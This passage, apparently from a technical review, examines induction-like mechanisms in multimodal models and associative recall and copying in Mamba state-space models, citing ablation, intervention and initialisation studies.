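|---|---|---|
| Highest prefix-matching scores on speech | 50 | large drop |
| Highest prefix-matching scores on text | 50 | large drop |
| On the speech list but not the text list | 25 | similarly large drop |
| On the text list but not the speech list | 25 | smaller drop |
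| Highest attention to random earlier tokens | 50 | slight improvement |
| Random selection from the remaining heads | 50 | small drop |

The contrast with random heads is good evidence that prefix-matching heads matter for this task in particular. It fits the results of *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024), where removing a small share of the induction heads in two text models reduced performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to near chance. But Yin and Steinhardt's correction may also apply to speech. Pouw and colleagues did not exclude function-vector heads from the knockouts, so some of the damage may come from losing those. The output measures also can't distinguish a model that no longer picks up the task from one that no longer produces intelligible speech.

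The top 50 heads for speech and the top 50 for text have 25 in common. SpiritLM's language model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 50 would share only two or three. The other 25 heads on each list may not be specialists for one modality, because the lists depend on a cutoff. A head that ranks tenth on speech and 51st on text counts as "unique" to speech even if it matches text almost as well.

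The knockouts don't establish specialisation either. The model had to produce speech, so heads that are good at matching speech were likely to matter more. Showing that a head serves only speech would also require a task with text output, on which removing the speech group has little effect and removing the text group has a large one. SpiritLM therefore has heads that favour one modality, but there is no good evidence yet that any head serves one exclusively.

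Copying heads can matter even when the examples contain none of the words in the new sentence, because speech units are much shorter than words and two sentences can share sounds without sharing words. Pouw and colleagues suggest that examples help to the extent that they contain units induction heads can match. Consistent with this, examples that shared words with the new sentence improved performance, whereas examples with similar meanings did not. Examples at double speed, which contain relatively fewer repeated units, made performance substantially worse. They have not tested this explanation by intervening on the heads in the different conditions.

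SpiritLM began as Llama-2-7B, a text model that already had induction heads, so it probably inherited at least some of them. Pouw and colleagues do not report how many heads the two models share, whereas Huang and colleagues report such a count for Qwen. Pouw and colleagues did find higher prefix-matching scores on text in Llama-2-7B than in SpiritLM, so further training on speech may have weakened the induction circuit.

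### Heads that attend to images

Other researchers have searched vision-language models for heads that deal with image content, without requiring a repeated pattern. Bi and colleagues asked nine models based on LLaVA to count objects in pictures. They identified "visual heads" by how much attention the answer token paid to the image and how concentrated that attention was. When they disabled the top 20 visual heads in the first third of the layers in two of the models, accuracy on three image benchmarks fell by about 20 to 30 percentage points. Disabling 20 random heads from the same layers lowered it by 2 to 4 points, and disabling the top 20 visual heads in the middle third lowered it by 10 to 15 points.

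The scores of individual heads correlated above 0.8 between models of the same family and below 0.1 between families. This would make sense if the text model's training largely determined which heads later attend to images. The low correlation between families is less informative, because head numbers are arbitrary and don't correspond across families.

How much such heads appear to matter depends on the task. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), removing the 20 heads that contributed most to vision lowered the share of captions that another model judged correct from 83% to 66%, and the captions became generic, with little connection to the picture. Question-answering accuracy was 68% both before and after the removal, and rose to 72% when only five or ten heads were removed.

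A visual head might only read out what a picture shows, which requires neither marking nor matching. Retrieval heads are more like induction heads because they find one relevant item in a long input. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid a sentence or picture among many others and measured each head's attention from the question to the hidden item. They then subtracted the attention the item received when the question was just "N/A", to remove any general preference for that position.

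In Qwen3-VL-8B, 46 of the top 58 heads for finding text were also among the top 58 in the text-only Qwen3-8B. Across six vision-language models, the top heads for finding text and for finding pictures overlapped by 51% on average, compared with about 5% for random lists of the same size. When the researchers showed the hidden sentence as a picture of text, the overlap with ordinary text rose to 79%. Which heads a model uses thus seems to depend on both what it has to find and whether that appears as text or as an image.

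When Li and colleagues disabled the retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, its score fell from 48.2% to 5.7% on questions about long documents and from 71.2% to 8.9% on questions about slides. Disabling the same number of random heads lowered the scores much less, to 32.2% and 52.6%, but those drops of 16 and 19 points are still about as large as the effect Huang and colleagues attribute to their ten heads. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Li and colleagues removed a larger share of the heads and used harder tasks, but the drops from random removal show why a control is necessary.

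Li and colleagues also blocked only the retrieval heads' attention from the question and answer to the hidden item. Performance again fell substantially, so these heads pass on information about the item. In the text task, this comes close to induction. The input might contain "The beacon over the hill is a lighthouse", and the question "What is the beacon over the hill?" repeats most of it, so the answer is what followed the repeated words. In the picture task, the model has to recognise which of several images appeared earlier, without copying anything that followed it. Success there shows matching across a long input, but not the rest of the induction circuit.

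### Task vectors shared between images and text

Vision-language models may also reuse the task codes that text models form from examples. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) tests whether such a code works on images. The researchers gave a model five text examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and recorded the vector at the last colon before an answer. They then showed the model an image with no examples, replaced the vector at the corresponding colon with the recorded one, and checked whether the answer was, for instance, the capital of the country in the picture.

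The replacement worked better than giving the model the same text examples directly.

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Idefics2 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The values are average accuracies over six tasks. With text examples in the prompt, the models often just described the picture instead of applying the task to it, even though a usable vector for the task was present. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples produce a noisier vector because the model first has to recognise what each picture shows.

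The vectors encoding a task can also come from a different model. Luo and colleagues took them from Vicuna and Mistral, the text models on which LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 are based, and inserted them into the vision-language models to perform the task on images. Accuracy was 0.37 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.52 for Idefics2, slightly higher than with the vision-language models' own vectors, even though the text models had never processed an image. No comparable experiment exists for the signatures of an induction circuit.

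These results are evidence that the model reuses a task code rather than induction. The image query comes with no examples to copy from, so the model has to supply the capital from its weights. A vector taken from a written instruction, which contains no example pairs, worked about as well as one from five examples. This parallels the visual task vectors in image-only models. A vision-language model that does well after a few examples may therefore be using a task code, an induction circuit or both.

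### Does the model use the example images?

A simpler explanation for much of this apparent learning is that the models rely on the text in the examples and largely ignore the images. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?* (2023) found that the images in the examples had minimal effect on performance, while the text mattered much more. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about later models.

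Other experiments found a larger role for images. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024), removing the example images or replacing them with random ones significantly reduced captioning and classification performance. Xu, Wang and colleagues found in *From Introspection to Best Practices* (2024) that the importance of each modality varies by task, which probably explains some of the disagreement. In October 2026, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* still described the question as contested, and listed copying, matching and majority voting among the shallow strategies that can be mistaken for learning from images.

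Copying the label of the example that looks most like the query may be a shallow strategy, but it is exactly what an induction circuit does. Majority voting does not require matching the query to an example, so a head that attended equally to every label could support it. Such a head might also get a fairly high induction score on a test that measures only attention to labels.

Open-MI partly guards against the text explanation. The text supplies two labels but doesn't indicate which belongs to the new image, so a model that ignored the images should get about half the answers right if the test is balanced. The intact model's accuracy of 0.74 is more than three standard errors above that, so it must have used the images. If its accuracy were instead 58.75%, the figure from the comparison of model sizes, the images would be contributing much less. The difference between these figures makes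 it more important to establish the baseline before attributing a drop to any particular head.

The text explanation is less plausible for the speech results, because SpiritLM had to produce speech, and changing only the speed of the example recordings affected both its accuracy and how fast it spoke. Changes to pitch and loudness had little effect.

### Reusing a text circuit and learning one from images

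This evidence makes it plausible that a circuit learned on text also works on other inputs. Heads in Qwen2.5-VL overlap with those in its text model, retrieval heads survive from Qwen3-8B, and task vectors transfer from text models to vision-language models. But only the overlap in Qwen2.5-VL concerns previous-token and induction heads, and the knockouts there are too imprecise to show that these heads work together as a circuit on images.

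An interchange intervention could test this directly. Suppose the context shows a cat with one label and a dog with another, and the query is another cat. In a second run, the two example images swap places while the labels stay where they are. One would then rerun the original input, but replace the previous-token heads' output at the label tokens with their output from the second run. If the answer switches to the other label, the heads' output at the label tokens carries the content of the images.

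A further experiment could take the marks from the text-only model as it processes the words "dog" and "cat" instead of the pictures. If inserting those marks into the vision-language model also switched its answer, that would be strong evidence that the model uses the text circuit on images. A failure would be less conclusive, because multimodal training may have changed the form of the marks without replacing the mechanism.

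None of this shows that learning from images alone can produce the circuit. Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA and SpiritLM all started from language models already trained on large amounts of text. Mantis-Fuyu's base model was trained from scratch on images and text together, with only a linear layer in place of an image encoder. Its shared task vectors therefore can't simply be left over from an earlier text model, but text was still part of its training throughout.

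Huang and colleagues trained small transformers jointly on two modalities, and the circuit came to depend on the second modality, which suggests that text doesn't have to come first. However, the "images" in that experiment were random vectors placed directly before their labels, and the labels acted as a small vocabulary. To show that vision alone can produce an induction circuit, researchers would have to find one in a model trained on images without any text.

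## Small Mamba models trained on associative recall

All the vision-language and speech models above contain attention heads, so an induction circuit learned on text can run in them without new components. Mamba has no attention heads, so a similar mechanism has to use its short convolution and recurrent state. Much of the detailed evidence on this comes from very small models trained from scratch only on associative recall.

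### Where the test comes from

Researchers used associative recall to test recurrent networks long before Mamba. Arora, Rathi and colleagues trace the task to the Neural Turing Machine of 2014, a recurrent network with a separate memory (*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, 2025). Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues credit a 2016 paper on recurrent networks with fast-changing weights (*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, 2026). Okpekpe and Orvieto credit Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads (*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, 2025).

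The test became influential because scores on it correlate strongly with performance at language modelling. According to Koren and colleagues, it guided the design of H3, an early state-space model for language, and of Based, which combines short convolutions with linear attention. Arora and colleagues describe Mamba as optimised for the test as well. An architecture tuned to a test may pass it for a narrow reason that accuracy alone would not reveal.

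### Corrupting a key and restoring it

Arora and colleagues trained models of several architectures on the same associative recall task and used interchange interventions to find out how each one solved it. Each document listed 32 key-value pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols, followed by a divider and one of the keys. No symbol could be both a key and a value. The models had two layers and widths from 16 to 256. They learned from 100,032 documents, with a training loss that counted only the answer, which was the value paired with the final key.

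| Architecture | How it mixes tokens | Best accuracy | Where restoring the key worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | softmax attention | 100% | stored value |
| Based | short convolution, then linear attention | 99.1% | stored value |
| Mamba | short convolution and recurrence in every layer | 91.3% | query token |
| Hyena | long convolutions with gates | about 30% | query token |
| H3 | state-space layers with gates | low | query token |

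The last column comes from the interventions. Take the familiar input A 2 C 3 F 9 C and replace the stored key C with another letter, giving A 2 K 3 F 9 C. The final C no longer matches anything, and the probability of 3 collapses. Arora and colleagues then ran the model on the corrupted input but restored one activation from the original run, and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

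$$\text{attribution} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

They restored the vector at the input to the second layer, separately for each position of interest. If restoring it at the stored value 3 recovers the answer, the first layer must have moved information about C to that position, as a previous-token head does. If only restoring it at the stored key recovers the answer, the information has not yet moved. If restoring it at the query token is enough, the first layer has already found the answer.

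Nearly every trained attention model had an attribution of 100% at the stored value, and Based behaved the same way. The best Mamba, Hyena and H3 models recovered almost entirely at the query token, which Arora and colleagues called direct retrieval. In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, they concluded that most state-space models, including Mamba, don't learn induction on this task.

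### Inside the Mamba layer

That test can only detect an association that passes from one layer to the next. In a transformer, the mark sits in the residual stream between two layers. Based also divides the work between layers, with a short convolution in the first and linear attention in the second. A Mamba layer contains a convolution followed by a recurrence, so it could mark and match within one layer, and only the answer would appear at the layer's output.

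One-layer attention and Based models failed at recall, but one-layer Mamba scored 96.3%, somewhat better than two-layer Mamba. Three-layer Mamba models usually retrieved the answer in the first layer and sometimes in the last.

Arora and colleagues then intervened inside the layer and found that, in most Mamba models that had learned the task, the short convolution in the first layer carried information about the stored key to the *next key*, one position after the stored value. In the example, information about C arrives at F.

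This is odd at first sight, but it works. When the model reaches F at position 5, a filter four tokens wide covers 2, C, 3 and F. The filter has separate weights for each channel of the vector, so some channels can carry the current token, others the token one step back, and others the token two steps back. Suppose the recurrence takes its key from two steps back, its value from one step back, and its query from the current token. It then writes these associations into its state:

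| Position | Token | Two steps back | One step back | Association written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | | | none |
| 2 | 2 | | A | none |
| 3 | C | A | 2 | A → 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | C | 2 → C |
| 5 | F | C | 3 | C → 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | F | 3 → F |
| 7 | C | F | 9 | F → 9 |

At position 7, the model queries the state with C and gets 3. The state holds the same associations as in the linear-attention version of the example, except that the model writes each one a position later and has not yet written the last. The final pair, F 9, has no next key, so the model has to store it at the query token, or at the divider if there is one.

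In this picture, changing the stored C to K makes the model write K → 3 at position 5, so the lookup for the final C returns nothing. Restoring the convolution's original output at that position makes the model write C → 3 again, even though the token at position 3 is still K. The experiments establish where the information goes, but the division into channels is only the simplest arrangement that would produce this result.

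Arora and colleagues also trained Mamba models with filters of different widths. Mamba failed at recall without a convolution or with a filter that covered only the current token, but a two-token filter was enough. A two-token filter can't bring C as far as F in one step, so a single layer with such a filter would have to join C and 3 at the position of 3, where a text transformer also joins them.

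Koren and colleagues found that version of the mechanism in a simplified Mamba with one layer, a two-token filter and no nonlinear parts. They trained it on multi-query recall, in which several keys return after the list. If $\xi_t$ is the previous token and the current one stacked together, the model's output is

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} G_{vv}\,\xi_\tau\,\big(\xi_\tau^\top G_{kq}\,\xi_t\big)$$

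The matrix $G_{kq}$ determines which stored tokens the model compares with which tokens at the query, and $G_{vv}$ determines what it returns. Four comparisons are possible, because either token of a stored pair could be matched with either the current token or the one before it. In the trained model, only the comparison between the first token of each stored pair and the current token was clearly nonzero, and the model returned the second token of the pair. For example, if the stored pair is "C 3" and the current token is C, the model matches the two Cs and copies 3.

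Because the model is linear, these two matrices describe its whole computation. The entries inside the active blocks were more complicated than a plain copy, and Koren and colleagues attribute the extra structure to the need to tell keys from values. They also describe the compressed state as a kind of hash table. Interventions show where the key's information goes, but not directly how the model matches it with the query. This result fills that gap, though the theory doesn't cover full Mamba.

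### Does this count as induction?

By the January 2026 revision, Arora and colleagues had changed their conclusion and claimed that Mamba performs induction, because its mechanism fits their new definition. They now define induction as a two-stage process in which the model first brings the key and value together at an intermediate token and later retrieves the association from there. They concede that moving both members of a pair to the following key is unusual.

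Under Arora and colleagues' earlier criterion it does not, because the association had to be at the stored value when the second layer received it, and in Mamba trained on ordinary recall the association is never there. Between the two readings, Arora and colleagues mainly changed where they looked and which positions they accepted, rather than the data.

The stricter reading has some merit. In a transformer, information written at a position stays there until a later head attends to it. Mamba adds C → 3 to its running state when it processes F, and at the end it reads that state rather than going back to position 5. "Stored at the next key" therefore describes when the model writes the association more than where it keeps it.

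But the second layer of Based is linear attention, which also sums associations into a state, and Arora and colleagues counted Based as an induction model from the start. If Based qualifies, excluding Mamba depends only on whether the mark crosses a boundary between layers. That seems a poor reason, since designers choose where to put that boundary. On the three tests set out for this comparison, Mamba comes close to attention on behaviour, passes on the flow of information, and fails on components because it has neither a previous-token head nor an induction head.

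The layer boundary does affect how far apart the joined tokens can be. A first layer with attention can mark a token with information from anywhere earlier in the input, while Mamba's four-token filter can only join tokens that are close together. Mamba's version of induction is therefore tied to local pairs, and a task that separates the two tokens in each pair should show whether Mamba has another way to recall them.

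### Pairs that are not adjacent

Arora and colleagues designed such a task, called associative treecall. In their example from ordinary language, the text begins "John had chicken and Mary had pork" and is followed by the question of who ate the chicken. The answer depends on sentence structure, and the distance between "John" and "chicken" would change if the text said "John decided to have chicken" instead.

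The documents come from an artificial grammar with random rules. Each rule produces a short phrase whose last symbol is the parent of the others. For example, a phrase ending in *a* might contain the symbol *b* and a smaller phrase, *d c*, giving *b d c a*. Here *c* is the parent of *d*, and *a* is the parent of both *b* and *c*. A symbol follows the document, and the model has to name its parent. The parent is three places to the right of *b* but one place to the right of *c*, and a longer inner phrase would push *a* further from *b*, so no fixed offset gives the right answer every time.

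Arora and colleagues used 20 symbols, with up to five in each phrase. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width, although a short filter seems poorly suited to the task. Attention and Based again stored the association at the value, which in this task is the parent symbol. Standard Mamba again recovered when the researchers restored the key or query token.

Without its convolution, Mamba still scored 93.4% at width 256, compared with 92.2% for Based, a difference too small to mean much with 320 test documents. However, its mechanism had unexpectedly changed. Restoring the parent's position at the input to the second layer now brought back most of the lost performance. The first layer had moved information about the child symbol to the parent, and the second layer retrieved it from there. This is two-layer induction even on the stricter reading, with a recurrence in place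 of the previous-token head.

High scores on treecall can overstate how well a model recalls associations, because the grammar makes some parents more likely than others and the model can learn those probabilities during training. Corrupting the key left accuracy well above zero, unlike in ordinary recall. One-layer attention, which fails at ordinary recall, still reached 74.7% on treecall, so a model can get a good part of its score without associating anything across two layers. The interventions avoid most of this problem because they measure only the part of the answer's probability that depends on the corrupted key.

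A second experiment kept a fifth of the possible query-answer combinations out of the training data. Attention at width 256 scored 95.6% on familiar combinations and 68.1% on new ones, while the best standard Mamba scored 65.0% on the new ones. Both models had memorised a good deal, but they also answered many of the new combinations correctly. Whether Mamba without its convolution would do as well on new combinations has not been tested.

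It is puzzling that the same architecture fails at ordinary recall, since a first layer that can carry a child's identity forward to a distant parent should manage one step from C to 3. This may be because treecall is easier to start learning. With 20 symbols and uneven odds, a model gets some answers right before it has any retrieval mechanism, which may help the two steps develop. In ordinary recall, with thousands of symbols and random pairings, a model gains little until both steps work together. Singh and colleagues found a similar difficulty in transformers, where the long plateau came from having to learn the parts of the circuit at once. If this explanation is right, Mamba without a convolution could represent the solution to ordinary recall, but training usually fails to find it.

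### Can Mamba manage without the convolution?

Okpekpe and Orvieto ran more than 3,000 training runs on two tasks, multi-query recall and copying a string, and found that Mamba succeeds only within a narrow range of learning rates. On recall, its accuracy was close to zero at most rates outside that range. Attention worked across a much wider range. After careful tuning, a one-layer Mamba scored 99% on recall with its convolution and 98% without it.

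That contradicts the failure that Arora and colleagues report, and their search over learning rates may partly explain the difference. Their highest rate was a thousand times their lowest, but each experiment included only about 200 models. With six architectures and five widths, that left about seven learning rates per setting, which could easily miss a narrow range of rates that work. Differences in the models may also have contributed.

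Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, investigated the disagreement by adding and removing a four-token convolution in several kinds of recurrent layer while keeping the state size fixed. Their models had one layer of width 32 and had to recall 32 pairs. One kind of layer followed Mamba-2, and another used the delta rule, which erases the value stored under a key before writing a new one. Their preprint is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed.

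| Study | Model | With convolution | Without convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | two-layer Mamba | 91% | fails |
| Koren and colleagues | simplified one-layer Mamba | almost perfect | fails |
| Okpekpe and Orvieto | one-layer Mamba, tuned | 99% | 98% |
| Boesch and Wee | Mamba-2 style, same learning rate | 59% | 15% |
| Boesch and Wee | Mamba-2 style, tuned | 99.7% for a related layer | 17% |
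| Boesch and Wee | delta rule with decay, same learning rate | 98% | 52% |
| Boesch and Wee | delta rule with decay, tuned | 99.9% | 87% |

Tuning recovered most of what the delta-rule model had lost but hardly helped the Mamba-2 version. A model that ignored the pairings could score about 7%. The "related layer" in the table is another recurrence with a simple decay, because Boesch and Wee did not report a tuned score for their own Mamba-2 version with its convolution. That version also trained worse than the official implementation, which reached 87% at the same learning rate and 95.5% after tuning, so the 17% is a doubtful guide to what Mamba-2 could achieve without its convolution.

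The simplified model's failure is even weaker evidence about full Mamba. If the recurrence only sums one term per token, and each term depends on that token alone, then the lists A 2 C 3 F 9 and A 2 F 3 C 9 produce the same state because they contain the same tokens. A later query for C therefore cannot return 3 for the first list and 9 for the second. Such a purely linear model needs a convolution or something like it to solve the task.

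This argument does not apply to full Mamba, because its decay rate depends on the current token. When the model processes 3, it can rescale what C has just added to the state, so the order of the tokens affects the state. The delta rule also lets a token change what earlier tokens stored. Mamba-2 is less flexible in this respect than the original Mamba because it has one decay value per head instead of many, which might help explain why the original did better without a convolution. Rescaling is only a possible way to bind neighbouring tokens, and it gets harder with 32 pairs because each new token can also rescale everything before it.

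Okpekpe and Orvieto did not intervene on their convolution-free models, so how those models reach 98% is unknown. They looked for signs of induction in the training curves and found no clear evidence, although Mamba's loss showed a bump somewhat like the one that accompanies induction heads in transformers. A loss curve is weak evidence either way, and applying the key-corruption test inside these models would be much more informative. If restoring the state's update at the stored value recovered the answer, the recurrence would be performing the convolution's function. If restoring anything before the query token failed to recover it, Mamba would have a different way of recalling pairs.

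The evidence so far indicates that Mamba models with a convolution use it to join keys to values, and that it makes the task much easier to learn but is probably not necessary. Two other results are consistent with the idea that the benefit comes from local mixing in general. Okpekpe and Orvieto raised the score of one-layer attention from 2% to 99% by adding a convolution before the queries, keys and values. Allen-Zhu reports that his "Canon layers", which compute weighted sums of neighbouring tokens, improve reasoning on synthetic tasks in several kinds of architecture.

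### From synthetic recall to language

A model can also fail a synthetic test more because of its training than its architecture. Boesch and Wee gave their recurrent models only four pairs, then distracting tokens and a query. Models that could recall 32 pairs without distractors stayed at chance even on the shortest sequences, while attention solved the task perfectly. When the researchers varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, so that the model also saw easy cases, a delta-rule model with a convolution solved the task in seven of ten runs with no change to its architecture. The initial failure could therefore have been mistaken for a sign that the state was too small.

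The pairs in these tests are also less ambiguous than repeats in real text, where a word may occur many times, each with a different continuation. In a harder version of the distractor task, Boesch and Wee reused the stored keys with new values and asked for the original value. One-layer models fell to chance. Two-layer models could solve it, and with a gradually lengthening distance they did so in nine of ten runs, but in none of ten runs without the convolution. A single marking and matching step within one layer may therefore not be enough when the model must also select the right earlier occurrence.

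Arora and colleagues tested only synthetic tasks, and the treecall result makes it hard to predict what Mamba does after training on language. Text contains adjacent repeats, which suit the short convolution, and relations over longer distances, which might encourage the two-layer version. Arora and colleagues suggest that the two-layer version could explain some of the induction-like behaviour in Mambas trained on natural language. The convolution could also contribute, since in one pretrained Mamba it shifts information about names to the following token.

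## How much a fixed-size state can copy and recall

Small Mamba models can store pairs in a recurrent state and look them up later, but the state has a fixed size, so it must run out of capacity at some input length. The failures researchers have observed may come from this limit, but a model can also fail because it hasn't learned to use the capacity it has.

Copying is a demanding test because the model has to keep the whole string. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) gave models a string of random letters followed by a marker, and the models had to reproduce the string.

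### Copying by looking up the last few letters

The ordinary induction circuit would fail at this task because the mark "follows C" would match about a dozen positions in a random string of 300 letters. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem with marks that record the last $n$ letters (an n-gram) instead of one.

In their construction, several heads in the first layer each average the token vectors over a short window of fixed length. Two such averages are enough to recover a single token. If $h_m$ is the average over the last $m$ tokens at position $i$, then

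$$(t+1)\,h_{t+1} - t\,h_t = x_{i-t}$$

because the two sums differ only in the token $t$ steps back. The layer combines these tokens into a key that holds the $n$ letters before each position, and into a query that holds the $n$ most recent letters, including the current one. A head in the second layer then finds the key that matches the query and copies the letter at that position. This is the induction circuit with several heads sharing the work of the previous-token head. The first few letters have no complete n-gram before them, so the construction finds those by position.

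Copying can go wrong only if the string contains the same n-gram twice. For a random string of $L$ letters from an alphabet of $K$, the probability of such a repeat is less than $L^2 K^{-n}$. With 300 letters from an alphabet of 26, this bound is about 20% for $n = 4$ and 0.8% for $n = 5$. Each extra letter in the n-gram divides the bound by 26, so a modest increase in the size of the vectors allows a much longer string.

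Jelassi and colleagues tested whether trained transformers work this way by planting repeated n-grams in the test strings. Accuracy stayed about the same for repeats of up to four letters and dropped for repeats of five or more. This is good evidence of lookup, because repeats of any length would not affect a model that only tracked its position in the string. The evidence is weaker for ordinary transformers, because the tested model used a special position encoding, Hard-ALiBi, that restricts some heads to short windows, as in the proof. The best version had six restricted heads, so its reliance on about five letters may partly reflect those built-in windows.

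### Why a fixed state must eventually fail

When a recurrent model starts to write its copy, everything it knows about the string is in its state. If the state can take $S$ different values, the model can produce at most $S$ different copies. There are $K^L$ equally likely strings, so

$$P(\text{perfect copy}) \le \frac{S}{K^L}$$

More parameters or a better update rule can't remove this limit. A state needs about $L \log_2 K$ bits to hold the string, and one that is ten bits short can copy at most one string in 1,024 without a mistake.

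The theorem only covers perfect copies, though. A state with room for 299 of the 300 letters would almost always fail this test, even though it would get 299 letters right. So the theorem gives the length at which perfect copying has to stop, but it doesn't imply that a model will lose the whole string.

### Copying and lookup in trained models

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters each. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba. On strings of up to 30 letters, they needed a tenth as many. An LSTM of 40 million parameters, the largest the team could train, did not learn the 300-letter task at all.

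They also trained models on strings of up to 50 letters until every model copied these perfectly, then tested them on longer strings. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. The transformers declined more gradually, and the one with Hard-ALiBi was still almost perfect at 1,000 letters.

Another experiment was closer to associative recall. The model was given a string, then an n-gram from it, and had to output the letters that followed the n-gram. After training on strings of up to 30 letters, transformers lost little accuracy at 100 letters, while Mamba did poorly beyond its training length. When the researchers put the n-gram before the string instead, Mamba generalized perfectly to longer strings and beat some of the transformers.

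When the n-gram comes before the string, Mamba can keep it in the state, compare it with the input as it arrives, and discard the rest, so it doesn't need to store any associations. Its success therefore shows that it can match n-grams over long inputs when the n-gram is given first, and that its difficulty lies in storing associations or retrieving them later.

The same gap appeared in pretrained language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Mamba was slightly better at predicting that text. But the smallest Pythia (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion) at finding a person's number in a phone book with at least 70 entries.

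Pythia was also much better at copying passages of ordinary text. Shuffling the words made both kinds of model worse, especially Mamba, and the largest Mamba failed on every shuffled passage of 300 tokens. Ordinary text is easier to compress than shuffled text, so Jelassi and colleagues took Mamba's larger drop as a sign of its limited memory. This is plausible, but shuffled text is also less like the models' training data.

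### Counting the bits

A letter from an alphabet of 26 carries $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits, so a random string of 300 letters carries about 1,410 bits.

The Mamba that copied these strings had 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and a state size of 32. Mamba normally doubles the width inside each layer, which gives

$$2 \times 1024 \times 32 = 65{,}536$$

numbers in the state of one layer, and about 1.6 million in the whole model. At 16 bits per number, that is some 25 million bits, nearly 18,000 times what the string requires. Even if each number could reliably hold only one bit, a single layer would have room for the string 46 times over.

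The theorem therefore can't explain the results at these lengths. Mamba did learn to copy 300-letter strings, but much more slowly than the transformers did. The Mamba trained on short strings failed at just over 50 letters, although a model of the same design could hold 300. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that a large state-space model may have enough bits and still not learn to use them. They attribute the gap in pretrained models to an architectural bias that makes copying easier for transformers.

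So either training failed to find a good way to use the state, or the kind of storage Mamba can learn wastes so much of the state that the raw bit count is misleading.

### Better starting weights

The evidence for a training problem comes from Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*. They changed only the initial weights and left the size of the state unchanged.

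Trockman and colleagues measured how much each earlier token contributed to the output in a small Mamba that had failed to copy 50-letter strings. Its layers mostly used the recent past. As in Vision Mamba, an earlier token's weight is the match between its vector $b_s$ and the current token's vector $c_t$, multiplied by every decay factor in between. If each factor is 0.9, only about 0.5% of the weight remains after 50 steps, so the model gets almost no training signal for matching distant tokens, however well $b_s$ and $c_t$ match. They therefore started the decay factors close to 1. They also made the weights that produce $b$ and $c$ similar to each other, so that tokens with similar vectors match from the start. The layer then starts training close to linear attention, which is why they call the method mimetic.

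Within a few hundred training steps, a four-layer Mamba with these starting weights learned to copy, with reasonable accuracy, strings twice as long as those it was trained on. Trockman and colleagues contrast this with the tens of thousands of steps in earlier work.

| Measure, for Mamba-2 | Default start | Mimetic start |
|---|---|---|
| State size needed for comparable copying | 512 | 32 |
| String length it could learn to copy | struggled at 1,000 | about 4,000 |
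| Input length for multi-query recall | about 900 | 1,800 or more |

With mimetic initialisation, a state one-sixteenth the size did about as well, so the default models were not close to the limit of what their states could hold. Pretraining has a similar effect. A Mamba already trained on text learned during fine-tuning to copy and recall about as well as a new model with mimetic initialisation. Some layers of pretrained Mambas had also developed the slow decay and similar weights for $b$ and $c$ that mimetic initialisation provides. Initialising every layer of a new model with the weights of one such layer made copying much easier to learn.

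The most useful change differed between versions of Mamba. In the original, slow decay accounted for nearly all the benefit. In Mamba-2, starting the short convolution as an identity, so that it passes on the current token without mixing in its neighbours, also helped. This may still be consistent with the evidence that Mamba uses the convolution to join keys to values, because training can change the convolution, and in a model with several layers, an earlier layer may already have joined them.

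A model can also copy without induction. In the argument behind the method, Trockman and colleagues assume that earlier layers have labelled each letter with its place in the string. The letter just written then has the same label as the next letter to copy, so the layer can find that letter by matching labels. Such a model would copy by counting places, without marking any letter as following C. The planted n-grams that Jelassi and colleagues used on transformers could show which method these Mambas learn, since repeats should not cause errors in a model that counts.

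The new starting weights don't close the gap with transformers. Trockman and colleagues report reliable copying at about twice the training length, and longer in some larger models, but say Mamba still can't generalise strongly to much longer strings. The original Mamba also struggled with large vocabularies, even with the new starting weights.

### Storing three pairs in a table

The other possibility was that Mamba stores pairs in a way that wastes most of the state. Koren and colleagues calculated how much state this method needs in their simplified Mamba, with a two-token convolution and no decay, gates or nonlinear parts.

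Take the familiar input A 2 C 3 F 9 C. Give each symbol a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that symbol's own place and zeros elsewhere. Write $e_C$ for the vector of C, and so on. At position 4, the convolution puts $e_C$, from the previous token, on top of $e_3$, from the current one. The model uses the upper half as the key and the lower half as the value, and adds their outer product $e_3 e_C^\top$ to the state. This is a table of zeros with a single 1, in row 3 and column C. After all three pairs, the part of the state that matters is

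| | A | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **9** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When C returns, the model multiplies the table by $e_C$. This picks out column C, which is the vector of 3.

The convolution also joins tokens from different pairs, such as 2 and the C after it. These entries don't interfere with recall here, because their keys are digits and the query is a letter. Koren and colleagues found that trained models similarly separate keys from values by placing them in different subspaces.

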